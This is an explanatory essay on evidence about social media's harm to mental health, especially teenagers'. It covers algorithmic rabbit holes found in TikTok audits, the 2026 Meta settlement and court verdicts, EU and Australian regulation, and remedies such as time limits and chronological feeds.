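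Facebook's spread through American colleges between 2004 and 2006 let researchers study its effect on whole communities. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health before and after it reached each college, using colleges that didn't yet have it as controls. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. They think this happened because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

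Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, after it had reached most of these colleges, so engagement ranking can't explain harm that arose when students were browsing one another's profiles. Experiments in which people leave a platform can't isolate the effect of ranking either, because leaving also removes friends' photos, private messages and advertisements. The *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* changed only the ranking and found no detectable effect on well-being. On present evidence, what people see of each other causes at least as much of the average harm as the order in which they see it.

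### The argument about teenagers

Most of these experiments involved adults, while the public argument is largely about adolescents. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. They found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that the analysis lumped television together with social media, and boys together with girls. When they looked only at girls and social media, the link with poor mental health was several times as strong.

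Both sides relied mostly on teenagers' own estimates of how long they spent on social media, which are a poor guide to actual use. Neither could tell whether heavy use was a cause or a result of unhappiness. A 2022 study by Orben and colleagues, which followed young people from one year to the next, found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. Lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use. The pattern suggests that young people are more sensitive to social media at some ages, although a change at home or at school could also have caused both the heavier use and the lower satisfaction.

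Haidt also points to the rise in depression among American teenagers since about 2012, when smartphones became common. The timing fits, but much else changed in those years, and trends differ between countries. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it accepted that some uses can be harmful.

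How young people use social media may matter more than how long they spend on it. In *JAMA* in 2025, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues analysed data on 4,285 American children followed from about the age of ten. Those whose use of social media was highly or increasingly compulsive had more than twice the risk of suicidal behaviour, whereas total screen time at the start made no clear difference. Compulsive use is a warning sign worth acting on in a clinic, but the study can't establish that it causes the behaviour. The questionnaire asks whether children use an app to forget their problems, so children who already have problems are more likely to be classed as compulsive users.

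### Rabbit holes and scripted accounts

The most serious accusation is that a feed can lead a sad teenager towards increasingly dark videos. This is hard to study in experiments, because no ethics board would let researchers steer real children towards such videos. Auditors instead create accounts in which they pose as children.

For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and its partners set up TikTok accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds in several countries. Some were automated and watched videos about mental health. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos TikTok showed these accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as it showed accounts with no interest in the subject. When researchers ran accounts by hand and rewatched sad videos, potentially harmful mental health videos made up more than half the feed within 20 minutes. In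 2025 Amnesty repeated the exercise with three accounts in France, and TikTok showed two of them videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes.

The comparison accounts make this good evidence that TikTok's ranker supplied the dark videos because of what an account had watched. It did so even though, as far as TikTok could tell, the accounts belonged to children. The European Commission has also listed rabbit holes among its concerns about TikTok.

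The audits are weaker evidence about real children. When *The Wall Street Journal* ran a similar test in 2021, TikTok objected that real people have varied interests and don't behave like scripted accounts. An invented example shows how much that difference can matter. Suppose 2% of videos are sad initially, and after every batch the ranker multiplies the odds of showing a sad video by the ratio of the viewer's completion rate for sad videos to their completion rate for other videos. A scripted account finishes every sad video and 10% of the rest, while a real teenager who is feeling low finishes 60% of the sad ones and 40% of the rest.

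| Batches watched | Sad videos, scripted account | Sad videos, teenager |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 17% | 3% |
| 2 | 67% | 4% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 54% |

The script greatly exaggerates the speed, but the teenager ends up in much the same place if their tastes stay the same. A real teenager might tire of sad videos after the third batch, or come to want more of them. A scripted account can't show which would happen, or whether the videos would make the teenager feel worse.

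Auditors can make test accounts more realistic by basing them on real viewing records. In a 2024 study of political videos on YouTube, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their accounts the histories of real users. Some accounts then kept copying what the users had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed the recommendations saw less partisan material than those that copied the users' choices, especially when the user had been watching a lot of it. Annie Chen and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans and found that the audience for extremist channels consisted mainly of people who already held resentful views, and who often arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites.

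I wouldn't assume that the reassuring findings about YouTube also apply to TikTok. People choose a YouTube video from a list of titles, whereas TikTok starts the next video for them and uses how long they hesitate to select later ones. The YouTube findings are also about political videos rather than despairing ones, and people who are already depressed are the least likely to steer away from despairing videos. Researchers still lack a large collection of real teenagers' feeds, matched with how those teenagers felt over the same months.

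### What a small average can hide

An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations after leaving Facebook could come from very different populations:

| Who changes after leaving | Average |
|---|---|
| Everyone improves by 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One person in ten improves by 0.6, the rest stay the same | 0.06 |
| Half improve by 0.5, the other half get worse by 0.38 | 0.06 |

In the first population, hardly anyone would notice the difference. In the second, a tenth of users suffer an effect ten times the average, which would be serious on a platform with billions of users. In the third, the platform helps as many people as it harms, so closing it would hurt half its users. The overall averages don't distinguish these populations. Even the spread of scores helps little, because the effect in the second population would widen it by less than 2%, which a study of 20,000 people could easily miss.

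Some groups may respond more strongly than others. In the 2020 experiments, women under 25 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram, and people over 35 for most of the benefit of leaving Facebook. The researchers described this analysis as exploratory, and comparing enough groups will produce some differences by chance. Self-control tools also did more for people who had scored high on the addiction questionnaire or wanted to cut down. In the Twitter data, likes seemed to have a somewhat stronger pull on people with depression.

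Group averages can still hide differences between individuals. In a 2020 study, Ine Beyens and colleagues questioned 63 Dutch teenagers about six times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46% of them generally felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. With so few answers from each teenager, some of that 10% may just have had a bad week. A more reliable method would be to have the same people leave a platform and return to it several times, and check whose mood changes each time. If the same few people improved every time they left, the platform would be harming them, however small the average effect, whereas if different people improved each time, the average would not be hiding a harmed group.

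## What have courts and regulators required, and would those changes work?

American courts and state governments have mostly restricted when and for how long teenagers can use feeds. The European Union also wants operators to change how posts are selected, and Australia plans to let everyone turn off personalised ranking. The best evidence favours time limits that people can't dismiss and feeds that don't select posts based on what people have viewed. But researchers have rarely tested either on teenagers, and most of the new rules haven't taken effect yet.

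### Two verdicts

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had damaged her mental health. The companies have appealed. In June the judge refused them a new trial. They had relied on Section 230, the American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to JOLT Digest, the judge rejected this defence because the verdict concerned design features, not content. Massachusetts's highest court had similarly ruled in April that Section 230 doesn't automatically shield companies from claims about how they design their products, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

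The Los Angeles case was a test case for thousands of similar lawsuits. At $6 million each, a thousand such verdicts would cost the companies $6 billion.

New Mexico's case against Meta went further. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports that in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm and to cap under-18s' use at 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, but a monthly cap would also allow six hours a day for half the month.

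These verdicts are narrow findings of fact. The Los Angeles jury decided whether the companies' negligence had harmed one person. It did not have to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of friends' photos, or determine what happens to the average user.

### What Meta agreed to

Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories settled with Meta on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. The same day, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have agreed to. It covers users aged 13 to 17 in the participating states.

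| Feature | Terms for under-18s | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Notifications | Muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | No change |
| Pauses | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | No change |
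| Like counts | Hidden by default | No change |
| Non-personalised feed | Offered as an option | No change |

Only a parent can loosen the daily limit. The limit doesn't count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes, so a teenager who has spent two hours on short clips can still watch a long video. The night block also leaves messaging open. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that this keeps teenagers in touch with friends and emergency help.

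The judgment requires Meta to hide like counts by default on everyone's posts, but a supervising parent can bring them back. Official summaries describe this term differently. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) calls it a "ban", and the Massachusetts summary mentions only teenagers' own posts.

The non-personalised feed contains only posts from accounts the teenager follows, newest first. Meta must offer it soon after identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Meta may not preselect either answer. It must introduce this option and the pauses by late December 2026, and most of the other changes by late February 2027.

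Critics object that the ranking remains in place. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the algorithmic feed as "largely untouched", although it shapes what teenagers see during the two hours they are allowed. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) adds that Meta may keep using behavioural data to learn what keeps people in the app.

### Why the deal depends on Meta's rivals

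Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. It announced about $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate award to Texas. The last $5 billion depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accepting comparable limits, and on the most profitable of them making comparable payments. The stricter time limits also depend on all three companies accepting comparable limits, but not on the payments.

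Meta's stated reason is that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another" (*Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026). Meta also has a commercial reason, because a rival without limits would gain the viewing time Meta loses.

Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and two colleagues examined the first argument in a letter that *JAMA* published in November. They used records of teenagers' app use from a large American study of child development to calculate what the rules would have blocked (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*).

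| Effect of the rules | Facebook and Instagram only | Five major platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers whom the two-hour limit would stop | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Time the limit would cut on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Time the night block would cut on very late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| School-hours notifications muted | 14 | 37 |

Meta's apps accounted for only about a fifth of the teenagers' time on the five platforms, which is why a limit on Meta alone would stop so few of them. Even these figures are upper bounds, as Hale acknowledges, because the calculation assumes that a teenager who reaches the limit doesn't open something else.

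Another advantage of a limit on every platform is that each student has less to miss if the whole class has to stop at the same time. Many students stayed on TikTok and Instagram because everyone else did.

However, the stricter limit is milder than it sounds, because it halves the time allowed for a teenager who uses only Instagram but changes nothing for one who spends an hour on each of Meta's apps.

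The arrangement also gives public officials a large financial stake in what Meta's competitors do. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying states a bounty to impose rules on its rivals. TikTok has since made a similar deal with Alabama. It will pay the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

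Keller considers TikTok's promises to Alabama weak compared with Meta's. If a state gives one of Meta's rivals easier terms on time limits, age checks or auditing, it must relax Meta's terms to match. Settlements with rivals could therefore loosen the limits as well as tighten them.

### What the internal documents revealed

Lawsuits have revealed evidence that researchers could not get by asking. According to the newsletter Platformer, the states alleged that Meta estimated hiding like counts would cut its advertising revenue by 1%, then declined to hide them by default. Meta has long said that its trial of hidden counts was inconclusive.

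Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 describe another Meta study, Project Mercury, from 2020. It found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta stopped the project, and its spokesman said the method was flawed. Participants' expectations may have inflated the result, as in other experiments of this kind, but the much larger experiments of 2020 also found a small improvement, so leaving Facebook probably does make people feel better.

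In October 2024, NPR published passages from TikTok's internal documents that Kentucky's attorney general had tried to black out in a lawsuit. They described a test of the app's default 60-minute limit for teenagers, which users could override. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent".

According to the same documents, it takes 260 videos to form a habit. Kentucky's lawyers calculated that someone could watch that many in under 35 minutes, assuming each video lasted eight seconds. At 20 seconds each, it would take almost an hour and a half. This threshold may also only identify people who already liked TikTok enough to keep watching. TikTok replied that the lawsuit "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

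In Oakland, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company had put profit before safety by focusing on how often and how long people used its products. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended its record (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta and the states settled before the jury reached a verdict.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted nothing, and the agreement generally can't be used as evidence in other cases. The size of the payment is also weak evidence for the allegations. The think tank AEI cites a report that the four states at trial wanted roughly $200 billion, and the guaranteed payments to all the settling states come to about 6% of that. A company that thought it had only a 7% chance of losing the full amount could save money on average by settling.

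The documents are therefore best judged separately. TikTok's test is good evidence about its time limit because it measured what people did. The estimate of lost revenue, if accurate, shows that Meta had a motive for keeping like counts visible, but not that the counts harmed anyone.

### What Europe wants to change

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok switch off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. In July it made similar preliminary findings against Facebook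 and Instagram.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Preliminary findings are formal accusations, and the company can see the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. In a final decision, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, nearly as much as the guaranteed part of its American settlement.

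In November 2026 the Commission added preliminary findings on rabbit holes, which TikTok also disputes. The Commission wants TikTok to change how it uses viewing time to choose videos. That change would address the cause more directly than a time limit, because the test accounts that posed as sad teenagers got darker feeds mainly by watching videos.

The size of the change would matter, though. In the invented example, the feed of a teenager who was feeling low went from 2% sad videos to 54% in ten batches, because each batch multiplied the odds of a sad video by 1.5. If the ranker multiplied the odds by the square root of 1.5 instead, the share would be 13% after ten batches but would still reach 54% after twenty. Giving viewing time less weight therefore slows the rise in sad videos without stopping it. A ceiling on their share would stop it, but the operator would have to decide which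 videos are too sad, and might restrict some that help.

The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act at the end of 2026 to deal with addictive design across consumer services. The Act would have no legal force until the European Parliament and national governments agreed on a text.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

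The ban covers a distorting effect as well as a distorting aim, so an operator can't escape it by saying that nobody planned the result. But the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue that the ban doesn't cover a ranker that learned the technique by itself. The harm must also be serious enough, which rules out a clickbait title that wastes half a minute. A ranker that keeps an insomniac awake with videos about illness might meet every condition if someone could prove what the lost sleep had done.

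### Australia's off switch

Australia announced a different approach in September 2026, which would require platforms to show new and existing users a notification offering them a choice of default feed, according to The New Indian Express' *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to A$109 million. The Express Tribune's *Australia introduces digital safety bill* (2026) reported the bill's introduction in mid-October.

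Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred feeds to start without the algorithm and let people opt in to it. The evidence on defaults supports them. Most people in the Netflix experiment said they disliked autoplay, yet all of them had it switched on. If anyone who dismisses the notification keeps the ranked feed, many people will keep it without choosing it.

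How long a user's choice of feed lasts also matters. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Bits of Freedom, the Dutch group that published Robbins's report, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to preserve people's choice when they closed and reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal.

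### Do time limits work?

Time limits work when people accept them or can't easily get round them. Adults who chose their own limits in the 2020 experiment cut their use by 22 minutes a day, while TikTok's limit, which was easy to override, cut use by only a minute and a half. Instagram's optional break reminders did little because few teenagers turned them on. Meta later turned them on by default, but teenagers could still swipe them away, according to PBS.

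Helen Thai and colleagues came close to testing the one-hour limit in 2023. They studied 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression, and asked a randomly chosen group to spend no more than an hour a day on social media for three weeks. That group averaged 78 minutes a day, compared with 188 in the control group, and ended up feeling better about their appearance and weight. However, the students had volunteered and knew what they were trying to do, so a 14-year-old whose app locks at eight in the evening may be annoyed rather than feel better.

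China's experience with compulsory limits is less encouraging. In 2019 the government restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. Their data didn't identify children's accounts, so they could have missed a change among children. Children could also have borrowed adults' accounts to get around the limit.

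Meta's limits depend on recognising teenagers too. Within a year, the commercial age checks it uses must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Among 600 younger and 400 older teenagers, up to 58 could still escape the limits. Heavy users have the strongest reason to evade them. Meta must also look for second accounts and limit repeated attempts at an age check, which should make evasion harder.

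The main argument for a night block is that it would improve sleep. Hale and her colleagues found that on nights when young people used their phones more than they usually did, they fell asleep over an hour later and slept over 20 minutes less. Because the study compared people with themselves, fixed differences between good and bad sleepers can't explain the result. But people may also use their phones because they can't sleep, so the comparison probably overstates what a block would achieve.

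### What happens without personalisation

Removing personalised ranking reduces use. In Kalra's experiment in India, people with random feeds spent 35% less time on the app. Use also fell in Meta's 2020 experiments. Facebook users with the ranked feed spent 73% more time than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so time was about 21% lower without ranking. On Instagram it was about 11% lower. Some of the people who lost the ranked Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which supports Meta's argument about rivals.

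Chronological and random feeds can reduce the time people spend on a platform but also show some people worse posts, so less time isn't always an improvement. An operator could avoid some of these posts by keeping its abuse and spam filters when it removes personalisation, as Meta may do under the settlement.

The best argument for giving teenagers a feed of only the accounts they follow is that it helps keep them out of rabbit holes. A sad 13-year-old who lingers on a despairing video won't be shown fifty more from strangers, because lingering no longer changes the feed. Such a feed does much less to reduce envy, since teenagers still see holiday photos and flattering selfies from people they know.

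### Telling the ranker what you want

Another remedy keeps the ranking but lets users adjust it. Existing controls often work badly. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation analysed YouTube's recommendations to 22,722 volunteers. Pressing "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers.

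Users also can't explain what was wrong with a video by pressing a button. CTRL-Rec is meant to solve this by letting them type requests to a recommender. Its designers used a language model to score in advance how well many items fitted many requests, then trained a smaller model to predict those scores. A new request therefore needs only one extra calculation, which would make the method practical on a large platform. But its small trial with films did not test whether it reduces compulsive use.

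Meta's app Threads has introduced something similar. Since early 2026, people in some countries have been able to post a request beginning "Dear Algo" and have their feed follow it for three days. No published trial seems to have measured whether this changes how long they spend on the app or whether they are glad of it later.

Typed requests could be most useful when people want one thing in advance but do another in the moment. Someone could ask in the afternoon for no videos about illness after midnight, and the ranker would apply that request at two in the morning, when the same person would otherwise have kept watching. This would work only if the ranker gave the request enough weight to override predicted viewing time, and the operator sets both weights.

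### When the ranker learns from the remedy

A change meant to help people can also produce data that trains the recommender system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and this effect continued after the campaign ended.

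The researchers attribute this to the recommender. The campaign changed what people looked at, and the software used this change to infer their tastes and shifted their feeds towards different categories of content. People then engaged more. Changes in the mix of categories and differences between users helped the researchers distinguish this explanation from simple persuasion or novelty.

Suppose an app spends two weeks urging people to try home-cooking videos, and someone who has never watched one watches ten. The ranker now has ten more data points about what that person watches, and the person will watch some of the new videos it suggests. A month later, the person is cooking slightly more but spending much more time scrolling. If the campaign were judged only by how many cooking videos people watched while it ran, it would look like a success.

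Meta's mandatory pauses could have a similar effect. Each pause gives people a moment to decide whether to go on, but it also gives Meta a record of who came back after which videos. A ranker trained to maximise total viewing could learn to place the video most likely to bring people back just before the pause. This failure is avoidable, because Meta must give the independent auditor data on how the pauses perform. The auditor would learn most by comparing teenagers' total use over several months, with some getting the pauses later than others.

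The daily limit changes the incentive more usefully, because once a teenager is certain to reach two hours, holding their attention for another minute doesn't increase their total time that day. But for the 92% whom a limit on Meta's apps alone would never stop, every extra minute still adds to their total. The exemption for long videos also weakens the limit because, as PPC Land points out, it gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards videos of 22 minutes or more.

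### What the changes would cost

Meta can easily afford the settlement. Even the maximum of $17.2 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. If hiding like counts does reduce advertising revenue by 1%, hiding them from every user would cost Meta about $2 billion a year, more than the settlement payments. Hiding them only from American teenagers would cost far less.

Changing the feed would be much more expensive. If revenue fell by the same proportion as time spent did in the 2020 experiments, giving everyone a chronological feed would cost Meta more than $20 billion a year. The loss might be smaller, because Meta could show more advertisements per minute and the first posts in a session may earn more than the last. It might also be larger, because ranked feeds help Meta learn which advertisements to show. The potential loss helps explain why Meta accepted a non-personalised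 feed as an option but not as the default.

Operators can improve a feed without losing this much. Facebook lost no measurable activity when it stopped rewarding "angry" reactions, and O'Brien and colleagues found that Twitter could send fewer notifications without reducing engagement. Regulators could start by asking for changes like these, but they might still not get the changes that cost operators money.

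### Is a feed free speech?

In the United States, operators argue that choosing posts is a form of speech, which the First Amendment protects from government restriction. Meta (2025) made this argument in its complaint against a California law that bars personalised feeds for minors without parental consent. It compared its feeds to the edited collections of other people's expression discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said that compiling others' speech can deserve protection. But the court said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds that respond "solely to how users act online".

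In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the California law. He held that the feeds carry users' speech, not the companies' own, and likened them to "dumb pipes", according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. X's published ranking system gives this view some support, because its main score consists of predictions about what each user will do. But large operators also lower the scores of posts that break their rules, which looks more like an editor's judgement. Since real feeds combine predictions with rule enforcement, the footnote may describe a kind of feed that no large operator runs.

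Teenagers have rights too, and Calvert (2026) argues in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests* that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful posts they enjoy. This objection is stronger against time limits than against limits on personalisation. A teenager with a chronological feed can still search for anything, while one who has used up two hours can't read even a public post in the app until the night block ends at 6 a.m. IAPP reports that a court blocked Virginia's attempt to impose a one-hour limit by law.

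Meta's settlement avoids that problem because Meta agreed to it. Lawfare calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressure a company into restricting speech that the Constitution would stop them from restricting themselves. IAPP replies that a voluntary agreement isn't open to the same objections. Neither account is complete. Meta had able lawyers and got terms it could accept, but it also faced a $200 billion claim, and the teenagers who will lose access had no part in the negotiations.

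One lawyer told the Daily Journal that the settlement leaves the defences based on Section 230 and the First Amendment unresolved, and that the New Mexico judgment could give Meta the chance to test them on appeal. If Meta wins on appeal, states may still be able to obtain limits by agreement, but they will have much less to bargain with.
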